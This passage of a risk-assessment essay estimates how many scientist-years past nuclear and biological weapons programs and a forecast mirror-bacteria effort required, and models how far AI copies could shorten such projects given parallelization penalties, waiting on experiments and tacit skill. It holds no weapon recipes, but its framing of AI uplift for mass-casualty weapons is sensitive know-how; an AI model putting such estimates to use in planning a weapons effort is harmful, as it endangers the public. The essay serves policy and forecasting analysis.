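In February 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference in Asilomar, California, signed a statement opposing the creation of mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety independently examined the 2024 analysis and, according to Cuéllar and colleagues, supported its key findings. Scientists met again at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, where they discussed which research to rule out. Another conference followed in Singapore in September 2026.

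Official bodies have differed over how far to go. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. In the same article, biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed the warning. The University of Kent's meeting report *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) describes some researchers who see self-replicating mirror systems as an attractive platform for medicine or manufacturing and others who would never allow them.

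These decisions affect the forecast. The 15-to-30-year estimate assumes that research continues as usual, and it was published partly to prevent that. In late 2025, Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria, although Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. If funders refuse to support such work and no mirror bacterium exists in 2055, it will be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the warning stopped the work.

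### What the forecasts say about AI

Neither the *Science* article nor the April 2025 slides mention AI. Cuéllar and colleagues mention it once, as something that might help a well-funded effort. An AI-generated summary at the top of The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* names AI and synthetic biology as bringing mirror life closer. KZ24 reports that The Economist has called for limits on AI systems that could help with the research. None of these sources estimates how many years, dollars or scientist-years AI would save.

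Nobody has published a breakdown of the 1,250 to 5,000 scientist-years by type of work, which an estimate would have to start from. AI could in principle supply much of the labor if most of that time went into design and analysis, but the saving would depend more on automated laboratories if most of it went into laboratory work. In either case, the ten-year minimum might hardly change, since the forecasters have not explained how much of it would be spent waiting for experiments rather than thinking.

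### How far such forecasts miss

A forecast has one clear advantage over a historical count because it concerns the weapon in question and doesn't require guessing how a mirror bacterium compares to a plutonium bomb. But nobody can check the forecast until the work is finished, so the best available test is how well people have predicted the cost of other large scientific projects.

The Human Genome Project shows that an early estimate of research effort can be roughly right. In 1988 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended spending $200 million a year for 15 years, or $3 billion. Work began in 1990 and ended in 2003, two years early, and the National Human Genome Research Institute puts the cost at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The estimate was easier to meet because the planners chose a realistic goal that did not require reading the whole genome, about 8 percent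 of which remained unread until 2022.

The atomic bomb is the discouraging precedent for estimating the effort before anyone has built the weapon. In 1941 Britain's MAUD Committee, whose report encouraged the Americans, estimated that a uranium plant able to supply three bombs a month would cost £5 million, then about $20 million. It thought the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The American plant that used the committee's preferred method cost $512 million, and the material for the first uranium bomb was not complete until July 1945.

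| Project | Forecast | Result | Cost compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium plant, forecast in 1941 | $20 million, first material by end of 1943 | $512 million, July 1945 | about 25 times |
| Human Genome Project, 1988 | $3 billion, 15 years | $2.7 billion, 13 years | 0.9 times |
| Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator, 1987 | $4.4 billion | Congress cancelled it in 1993, when estimates had passed $11 billion | at least 2.5 times |
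| James Webb Space Telescope, 2009 | $5 billion, launch in 2014 | $9.7 billion, launch in 2021 | about 2 times |

Four well-known projects are not a fair sample, but larger collections suggest that the genome project was the exception. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Bent Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent of more than 16,000 large projects met their forecasts for both cost and time. Most projects in the collection were in construction or computing, which should be easier to predict than new science.

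The genome project was also easier to forecast than a mirror bacterium would be. In 1988 biologists could already read DNA, and the planners had to estimate how much faster and cheaper they could make it. Nobody can currently build a mirror bacterium, so the uranium plant is a closer comparison, because the committee was pricing a kind of plant that nobody had built. If the forecast for mirror bacteria were as far off as the committee's, the effort would cost $12 billion to $25 billion and take roughly 30,000 to 125,000 scientist-years, about as much as the entire Soviet biological program after 1973.

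Estimates can also be too high, especially over long periods. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022. Similarly, $1 billion might be a fair estimate for an effort that started in 2025 and far too high for one that started in 2040.

The historical counts have different errors. The Manhattan Project's records have gaps, and applying its count to another weapon adds an error that nobody can measure. The count is close to the mirror-bacteria forecast, but this is weak support for either figure because the forecast depends on an assumed cost per researcher.

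More frequent forecasts on smaller questions would at least create a record people could check. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which collects predictions from the public, is doing this to help identify scientific milestones and bottlenecks on the way to mirror life. Two of its first questions are whether research funders and governments will tighten oversight of mirror biology by the end of 2030. The answers will show how well its forecasters predict policy, but they may be much better or worse at predicting laboratory work.

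## From scientist-years to AI capability

The table puts the six programs and the one forecast side by side. The research column counts only trained researchers. The other columns use whatever units the evidence allows.

| Case | Research labor, scientist-years | Total labor | Money | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | about 3,000 (1,500 to 6,000) | about 176,000 person-years | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 | 3 years | Two types of atomic bomb |
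| Livermore design exercise | about 3 | no separate figure | no figure | 2.5 years | A bomb design on paper |
| Soviet atomic bomb | 2,900 to 6,900 | 330,000 to 460,000 people in 1950 | unknown | 4 years | A copy of the American plutonium bomb |
| Iraqi nuclear program | unknown | about 35,000 person-years (disputed) | $10 billion (disputed) | 10 years | A few grams of material, an unfinished design |
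| Soviet biological program from 1973 | 30,000 to 185,000 | about 65,000 people at its peak | 100 to 200 million rubles a year at its height | 19 years | 11 agents for use against people, seven of them on the older list |
| American biological program | 6,000 to 12,000 | about 3,900 people at its wartime peak | about $700 million | 26 years | Seven agents ready for use |
| Mirror bacteria (forecast) | 1,250 to 5,000 | unknown | $500 million to $1 billion | more than 10 years | Nobody has made one |

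Every program that finished a weapon used at least thousands of scientist-years of research. The Livermore exercise used about three scientist-years because it covered only the design. Research was 1 to 3 percent of the labor in the atomic programs and a larger share in the biological ones.

The amount of research labor in a weapons program does not reliably predict what the program achieves or how long it takes. The Soviet biological program used at least ten times as much research labor as the Manhattan Project and mostly improved weapons it already had. Mirror bacteria are forecast to require about as much research labor as the atomic bomb, but at least three times as long. The Manhattan Project is the best documented of these cases for estimating the labor needed to develop a new kind of weapon, so the conversion below starts from numbers close to it.

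### Counting copies as researchers

Human-equivalent labor, written A, is the number of human researchers whose output a group of AI copies would match:

A = copies × hours factor × speed × quality

- Copies: how many instances of the AI run at the same time.
- Hours factor: how many more hours a copy works than a person. A year has 8,760 hours and a researcher works about 2,000 of them, which gives 4.4. MacAskill and Moorhouse use about 5 for robots that replace people working a 40-hour week.
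- Speed: how much work a copy gets through in an hour, compared with a person.
- Quality: how much of that work is as useful as a trained researcher's, after subtracting mistakes, pointless experiments and the time people spend checking. At a quality of 0.1, ten hours of a copy's work are worth one hour of a researcher's.

The second step turns labor into calendar time. If H researchers took T_h years, then A human-equivalents would take

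T = T_h × (H / A)^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) sets the parallelization penalty, which is how much output per worker falls when more people work on the same problem at once. At λ = 1 there is no penalty, so twice as many researchers finish in half the time. At λ = 0.5, twice as many researchers need 71 percent of the original time, because they repeat each other's work and wait for each other's results.

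The formula comes from a standard economic model in which the pace of discovery rises with research effort to the power λ. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies the same exponent to AI companies and assumes it is at most 1. The formula assumes the weapon takes a fixed amount of research, so it doesn't cover cases where scientists discover halfway through that the weapon needs far more.

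### How large is the penalty?

MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75, a value from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It implies that a hundred times as much research effort speeds up progress about 30 times. They also cite evidence that λ is above 0.5. According to the economists Ekerdt and Wu, about half of the apparent penalty for adding researchers arises because a growing field has to hire less able people. Copies of an AI don't get worse as their number grows, so MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers.

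However, copies of the same AI may tend to have the same ideas. *AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a small test in which AI "laboratories", groups of software agents, ran machine learning experiments and wrote up the results. One laboratory working alone wrote 40 papers and reached an accuracy of 78.2 percent. Three working in parallel wrote 120 papers and reached 79.8 percent. The three hit intermediate targets sooner but sometimes ran nearly the same experiments. This was one software task on a small scale, so it isn't enough to estimate λ.

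The published values of λ describe research across whole economies over decades. A single project could have a much lower λ, especially if it has what Levin and Maas call a small "surface area" and depends on a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs. Its λ would probably also fall as the workforce grew, because researchers would take the easily divided tasks first.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of their model that works this way. In that version, multiplying research effort by ten million speeds up progress only about 13 times, whereas a constant λ of 0.75 would speed it up nearly 180,000 times. We can't tell from existing data which version is right, because nobody has ever multiplied a research workforce by anything like that much.

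### A worked example

The inputs in this example are illustrative. They describe no real AI system or weapon.

- Human program: H = 3,000 researchers for T_h = 2.5 years, or 7,500 scientist-years. This is close to the Manhattan Project's research labor if the industrial engineers are included.
- AI workforce: 30,000 copies, hours factor 4.4, speed 1, quality 0.1.
- Human-equivalent labor: A = 30,000 × 4.4 × 1 × 0.1 = 13,200 researchers.
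- Time at λ = 1: 2.5 × (3,000 / 13,200) = 0.57 years, or about 7 months.
- Time at λ = 0.5: 2.5 × √(3,000 / 13,200) = 1.19 years, or about 14 months.

Quality is the least known of the inputs, and changing it alone moves the answer from weeks to years.

| Quality | Human-equivalent researchers | Time at λ = 1 | Time at λ = 0.75 | Time at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132,000 | 3 weeks | 1.8 months | 4.5 months |
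| 0.3 | 39,600 | 2.3 months | 4.3 months | 8.3 months |
| 0.1 | 13,200 | 6.8 months | 9.9 months | 14 months |
| 0.03 | 3,960 | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.01 | 1,320 | 5.7 years | 4.6 years | 3.8 years |

At a quality of about 0.023, the copies match the original 3,000 researchers, and λ does not affect the time. Below that quality, a lower λ shortens the time, because a smaller workforce wastes less effort on duplication.

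The formula gives absurd results when the workforce is much larger than any in history. At λ = 0.75, it implies that Dario Amodei's country of 50 million geniuses, each working ten times as fast as a person, would finish the same project in under an hour. If λ falls as the workforce grows, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's alternative version, the project would take nearly three months. Neither figure includes the time spent waiting for experiments. The formula is most believable when A is within about a factor of ten of H.

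### Putting a number on quality

The quality factor has to be a ratio, such as "twice as good a researcher", and benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, may not provide one. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores can only rank systems. A system that scores 80 is better than one that scores 40, but not necessarily twice as good a researcher.

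We can instead estimate a rough ratio from how much people value AI help at work. In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the agents work 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power.

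- If 60 percent of a team with agents is worth the whole team without them, each researcher with agents does the work of 1 / 0.6 = 1.67 researchers.
- The agents' share of that is 0.67 of a researcher.
- Speed × quality: 0.67 / 5.7 ≈ 0.12.

If the agents would still do the same total work after the team shrank, the result is 0.07. Both figures are close to the 0.1 in the worked example, but they rest on opinions about a hypothetical trade. They also describe agents working on software, supervised by people who choose suitable tasks and discard bad results. No comparable figures exist for physics, chemistry or biology laboratories.

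The same report says the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at the prices the company charges customers, which gives a rough price of $420 per agent working day. At that price, 30,000 copies running around the clock would cost $38 million a day, and the project in the worked example would cost roughly $8 billion to $16 billion in computing. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that the Manhattan Project's peak share of the American economy would be about $122 billion a year today. A large state could therefore easily pay for the copies, but few private groups could.

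### Why a count does not fix a capability level

A weapons program that takes ten thousand scientist-years consists of many shorter tasks, so its size doesn't imply that an AI must be able to do a task lasting ten thousand years. At 2,000 hours a year, the program comes to 20 million hours, which could be 500,000 tasks of one week or 40,000 tasks of three months. Mary Frankel's instruction sheets at Los Alamos similarly divided hard calculations into shorter tasks.

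Somebody still has to divide the work, set priorities and notice when the plan is wrong. In 1944 the plutonium measurements were a short task, but deciding how to respond to them required people who understood the whole program. An AI that could do every one-week task but could not plan or judge would give its users many assistants, but the project would still depend on whoever directed them.

Reliability also limits what extra copies can do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions a model by Ord in which an AI has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task, measured in the hours a skilled person would take. Such an AI might, for example, complete half of all one-week tasks.

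- Four-week tasks: it completes 1 in 16.
- Twelve-week tasks: 1 in about 4,100.
- Twenty-four-week tasks: 1 in about 17 million.

If 30,000 copies tried the same twelve-week task, about seven would succeed. That is enough if a quick test can identify the right answers, as with a mathematical proof or a computer program. If testing an answer means building something, the users would have to find about seven correct answers among nearly 30,000 wrong ones. If the task took twenty-four weeks, probably none of the copies would succeed.

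Tadepalli makes a related objection to adding up labor at all. In the usual economic model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and separates two quantities that the simple formula combines. Capability is the share of research tasks an AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

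In this model, the tasks an AI can't do limit the whole project. If L people work with unlimited AI labor, and the AI can do a share α of the tasks, their combined output can't exceed that of

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) researchers.

Here σ measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Tadepalli's main value is 0.61. At σ = 0, no task can substitute for another.

To match 3,000 researchers, a project whose AI could do half of the tasks would need at least 500 people at σ = 0.61, or 1,500 at σ = 0. If the AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the project would need at least 8 people at σ = 0.61, or 300 at σ = 0. An AI working without people would produce nothing if it lacked even one necessary ability. An AI acting alone therefore needs a more complete set of abilities than one helping a state, even if both have the same number of copies. Tadepalli chose the value of σ to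 describe AI research, and the right value for weapons research might be quite different.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) reaches a similar result with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If a tenth of a project consists of thinking that people must do in sequence, no number of AI agents can make it more than ten times as fast. The 2.5-year program in the worked example would take at least three months. The paper uses simulations to check the consequences of its assumptions. It assumes that novel parts of a task always need human thought, so its argument weakens as AI gets better at novel work.

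### Did a few people matter more than the total?

A count of scientist-years gives John von Neumann and a new graduate the same weight. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that exceptional researchers in some fields can be hundreds of times as productive as their peers, judged mainly by citations. They also describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, beat tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves with advice from four world-class players.

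Citations measure credit, which tends to go to the most famous member of a team, and a chess game can't be divided among players as a research program can. The history of the bomb gives better evidence, though it is mixed. The Berkeley meeting of 1942 and the two consultants on implosion show how much a few people could contribute, but their insights were useful only because hundreds of less famous scientists could measure, calculate and test. The three Livermore designers were capable but not famous, and they still produced a credible design.

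Exceptional people probably mattered most at a few points where the program could have stopped or gone wrong, and the total amount of research work mattered more the rest of the time. If so, the quality factor shouldn't be a single average. A workforce of 3,000 people includes a few who are far better than the rest, whereas 30,000 copies of one AI all have about the same ability. Adding copies of an ordinary AI won't produce a scientist like von Neumann, but with an exceptional AI, the program would have more first-rate scientists than any country has ever employed.

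### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much an AI can do by itself comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues (2025) defined an AI's 50 percent time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. They timed experts on a set of tasks and then had AI systems attempt the same ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about one working week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach three months of work in a little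 over a year and a scientist-year in about 20 months.

Tadepalli uses the horizon to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. If task lengths in AI research follow the same pattern as in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60 percent (plausible range 30 to 73 percent) of the work that only people could do before. The estimate assumes that a task's difficulty depends on its length, so an AI that can do week-long tasks can do all shorter ones.

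METR's new results don't fit that assumption well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests that relied on judgment. METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models improve fastest on those. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics and warned that it might not extend to other work.

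Horizons are also becoming expensive to measure. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on LessWrong, estimates that having two experts complete each of 50 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars. If each task took one scientist-year, the same exercise would take 100 scientist-years, so nobody is likely to test an AI directly on the longest parts of a weapons program.

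The strongest reason to doubt the measure comes from the AI companies' own data. On real research tasks at OpenAI, agents complete 46 percent of those that would take a person two to four hours and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 percent in March. On this evidence, the 50 percent horizon is at most a few hours, less than a tenth of the working week METR estimates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from this and similar Google data that benchmarks are much tidier than real work and greatly exaggerate what AI can do.

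The OpenAI figures have their own bias, because researchers may give harder tasks to better agents, which would hide some of the improvement. Even so, OpenAI's success rates have at least doubled in about eight months. The figures come from work that somebody needed done, so they are probably closer to the results agents would get in a weapons program.

### AI research inside the companies

OpenAI's agents are much better at some kinds of research work than others. They succeed in 79 percent of attempts to monitor model training and 72 percent of attempts to answer technical questions, but only 29 percent of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. Staff who worked on the company's latest models said the key ideas still came mostly from humans, although one researcher credited an agent with suggesting important ones.

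Anthropic measures how much of its research AI has automated. Tadepalli describes how the company divided its work on new models into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spend on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company publishes only overall shares, not the list of categories or their ratings, so outsiders can't check the result.

METR made a more independent assessment. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. Its main conclusion, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. METR attributes most of the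 current acceleration to the use of AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

The estimate depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that alternative methods give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

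METR's report compares a claimed increase in labor with a measured increase in progress. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Benchmark scores improved only 1.9 times as fast. If both numbers were right and labor were the only limit, λ would be about 0.26, far below the published estimates.

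The staff are probably too optimistic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated their answers as very weak evidence, because they gave them with little thought and a faster individual doesn't make the whole company equally fast. At λ = 0.75, progress 1.9 times as fast would require only 2.4 times as much research labor, compared with the staff's estimate of 12. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also explain some of the difference, although METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the coming year. Using 12 in the conversion formula would give a much shorter time than the company's actual progress supports.

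High benchmark scores don't guarantee useful work outside these companies either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models. But it may be getting closer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

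All of these measurements concern software, mathematics or desk work, and none involved a laboratory. Machine learning research is unusually easy to hand to an AI, because its experiments are computer programs that often return results within hours. A quality factor based on these measurements is therefore probably too high for any weapon whose development depends on physical experiments.

### The case for a fast conversion

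MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the total amount of AI research labor to grow so quickly that its starting point hardly matters. They estimate that the computing power needed to run an AI of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available grows 2.5 times. Together, these trends would multiply the number of copies that could be run by 25 each year.

That growth greatly shortens the project in the worked example. At a quality of 0.01 and λ = 1, the project takes 5.7 years with a fixed workforce, but 11 months if the workforce starts at the same size and grows 25-fold a year. Tadepalli finds slower efficiency gains, about 2.5-fold a year, which would make the project take 16 months. An error in the quality factor that seems to change the project's length by years may therefore change it by only months, if the program can use all of the growth.

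They also think AI has advantages that are not captured by a comparison with human hours. A copy could be expert in many fields at once and apply ideas from one to another. It could study a new area of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years, or work on a single problem for thousands of human lifetimes. Their most concrete example is AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind that has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. They estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years and 300 billion hours of research to do what it did in one year.

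The AlphaFold figure also shows how easily labor equivalents can mislead. Three hundred billion hours is 150 million scientist-years, or 50,000 times the research labor of the Manhattan Project. AlphaFold was a major achievement, but it wasn't equivalent to 50,000 Manhattan Projects. It did one kind of task for 200 million proteins, most of which no laboratory would have paid to study.

Rapid growth in the number of copies also helps research less than it seems to if all the copies lack the same ability. Much of the 25-fold growth comes from running the same AI more cheaply, which is efficiency in Tadepalli's sense and doesn't let the AI do new kinds of task. If an AI can't tell a promising line of research from a hopeless one, running 25 times as many copies will also multiply the work done on hopeless lines by 25.

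MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that progress can make each copy smarter as well as cheaper to run, and they think their estimate is too low because it leaves this out. METR's time horizons support them on tasks with checkable answers. The evidence is much weaker for judgment, and research on a novel weapon would need a great deal of it.

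## Experiments and laboratory skill

Extra research labor cannot shorten the time researchers spend waiting for results. More scientists do not make cells grow faster, and Los Alamos could not measure reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some. Even unlimited AI labor would not remove delays of this kind, but the conversion from scientist-years to calendar time assumed that extra labor could shorten every part of a project.

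### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law applies to waiting just as it does to thinking that people must do in sequence. It takes its name from the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program they can share. If w is the share of the original time that went on waiting that AI can't shorten, the project takes

T = w × T_h + (1 − w) × T_h × (H / A)^λ

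A is the labor of the AI copies, and the other symbols mean the same as before. T never falls below w × T_h, however large A becomes.

In the worked example, 3,000 people took 2.5 years and the AI copies matched 13,200 researchers. If half of the 2.5 years was waiting:

- Waiting: 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 years, or 15 months.
- Everything else at λ = 1: 1.25 × (3,000 / 13,200) = 0.28 years, for a total of about 18 months.
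- Everything else at λ = 0.5: 1.25 × √(3,000 / 13,200) = 0.60 years, for a total of about 22 months.

Without any waiting, the same copies finished in 7 and 14 months. The next table shows how the total changes with w at λ = 1.

| Share of time spent waiting | Labor of 13,200 researchers | Labor of 132,000 researchers | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 months | 3 weeks | no minimum |
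| 10% | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |
| 25% | 12.6 months | 8.0 months | 7.5 months |
| 50% | 18.4 months | 15.3 months | 15 months |
| 80% | 25.4 months | 24.1 months | 24 months |

When half the time is spent waiting, ten times as much labor saves only three months. Uncertainty about the quality of AI research, which dominated the earlier estimates, then matters much less than uncertainty about w.

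The records of past weapons programs don't divide their time this way, so 50 percent is only an illustration. The share is also easy to misjudge, because researchers usually plan the next experiment while the current one runs, and everyone in a laboratory can be busy while the project waits for a result. Some waiting is also due to a shortage of equipment. If ten teams share one microscope, buying nine more removes the queue, but the cells still take just as long to grow.

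Tadepalli's limit on projects with tasks that AI can't do has a similar form. However, hiring more people raises that limit in proportion, but doesn't make cells grow faster.

### Choosing better experiments

The minimum of 15 months assumes that the AI would need the same sequence of experiments as the human researchers. Better planning could make some of these experiments unnecessary. If it halved the waiting time, the total at λ = 1 would fall from 18 months to 11.

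Planning can reduce the number of tests a project needs, but only up to a point. Suppose exactly one of 64 candidate materials works, and a test can show whether a group of candidates includes it. Testing the candidates one by one takes about 32 tests on average, while testing half of the remaining candidates each time takes six. Even the most intelligent planner can't guarantee an answer in fewer than six yes-or-no tests, because no test is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining candidates.

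A good theory might reduce the number of rounds further, to three, by ruling out 56 of the 64 candidates in advance. A laboratory with enough equipment could finish in one round by testing all 64 separately at the same time. So an AI with a weak theory and little equipment would gain the least from its extra thinking.

### What simulation can replace

A simulation replaces a physical test with a calculation. Nuclear weapons are a favorable case for simulation because their designers had well-established physics, the fastest computers in the world and good reasons to avoid expensive tests. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

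The designers' computer programs had between 100,000 and a million lines of code, but one designer said they accounted for at best 95 percent of the physical phenomena, and sometimes only 50 percent. A prediction counted as "pretty good" if the measured explosive power came within 25 percent of it. Designers would not use a new program until it reproduced the results of earlier tests. Between 10 and 30 percent of American nuclear tests were done to investigate the physics and the computer models rather than to try out a particular weapon.

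On this account, simulation let designers learn more from each test but still depended on tests. A new kind of weapon has no earlier tests to check a simulation against.

Weapons designers had some interest in saying that tests were necessary. The Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?* describes tests as the main product of the Livermore laboratory, which argued in the 1980s that nobody could be sure of aging weapons without them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, publicly disagreed because he thought experienced judgment and remanufacture could keep the weapons reliable. The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992 and still relies on its arsenal, which suggests that Kidder was at least partly right. But those weapons are based on designs that had been proved in earlier tests.

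### Labor in place of equipment

In Tadepalli's formula, σ measured how well one task could make up for another. Economists call this number the elasticity of substitution, and they also use it for inputs such as research labor, L, and equipment for experiments, K. A standard formula for their combined output is

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight given to equipment. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of equipment sets a ceiling on output. At σ = 1 or above there is no ceiling, although each extra researcher may add less than the one before. With equal weights, a laboratory that multiplied its research labor by 100 without buying any equipment would get these results:

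| σ | Increase in research output |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times |

The last value comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ for AI research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. They used how strongly the companies shifted from staff toward computing as an indication of how well one replaces the other, and got an estimate of 2.58.

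Whitfill and Wu then tried a version that counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Such experiments need more computing as the models grow. This version gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. The same 27 yearly observations therefore support both a 35-fold gain from extra labor and no gain at all. The data are also rough, because the estimates assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

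The right answer depends on whether small, cheap experiments can predict what would happen at full size. The same is true in a physical laboratory. If a test on a few grams of material or a dish of cells predicts the behavior of the finished product, clever researchers can make a lot of progress with little equipment. Otherwise, they have to build and test the full-sized product. Nobody has made a comparable estimate of σ for weapons research.

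### Why physics and biology differ

Nuclear designers could start from equations they trusted, but biologists have no equations that reliably predict how an altered microbe will behave in a living body, so they have to test more possibilities by experiment. These experiments can go only as fast as the organisms grow. Some results also depend on local conditions, such as the acidity of the water, which makes it harder for one laboratory to reuse another's findings.

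On the other hand, many biological experiments are small and cheap. A laboratory can run thousands of them at the same time, which a program short of plutonium could not do. Biological research may therefore involve more waiting in each round of experiments but require fewer rounds.

AlphaFold shows that computing can replace some biological laboratory work almost entirely, but it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over about fifty years. AI is likely to do best where such data exist. Much of the relevant data would be missing for a weapon that nobody has built.

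### Skill that people can't write down

Experiments also depend on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. In the 1995 newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi compare it to riding a bicycle, which most people can do but few can explain. They argue that nuclear weapons depend on many such skills, so if the world stopped making the weapons and the last designers died without training successors, later scientists would have to reinvent much of the work, even if they had the documents.

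The evidence includes the history of Los Alamos. The laboratory's test implosions used more than 20,000 explosive castings in 18 months, although the physicist Eugene Wigner had told a colleague that designing a bomb would be easy once the plants had produced the material.

In interviews, nuclear weapons designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer with the right physics background needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. The United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s. One designer tried to put everything a designer needed to know into a classified textbook, but gave up.

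These training times can't apply to every bomb, because the three young physicists in the Livermore exercise produced a credible design in less than three years. Their design was only on paper, while the designers in the interviews had to judge how real weapons would perform after years in storage or with small manufacturing faults.

The third source of evidence is programs that started with a description of someone else's bomb. Several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took longer to make its own version than the Manhattan Project had taken to make the original. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, adds the case of Livermore, which opened in 1952 with access to everything Los Alamos had written down and failed in its first two tests.

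Other causes could explain both cases. Postwar Britain had far less money and industry than the United States. Dennis acknowledges that Livermore's designers were deliberately trying new designs and materials, so they may have failed because the task was new rather than because they lacked practice. If so, anyone trying to invent a new kind of weapon could face the same difficulty.

Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge would probably not stop a program, but would make it slower, more expensive and more likely to fail early on. MacKenzie and Spinardi similarly concede that a later program would know the weapon could work, could recruit people from civilian nuclear power, and might find a simpler route than earlier states had taken. A program to build a novel weapon would lack at least the first of these advantages.

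The need for skill can also fall over time. When PCR, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and Dennis points out that laboratories now buy one. This helps most with well-known procedures, because manufacturers don't sell machines for steps that no one has performed.

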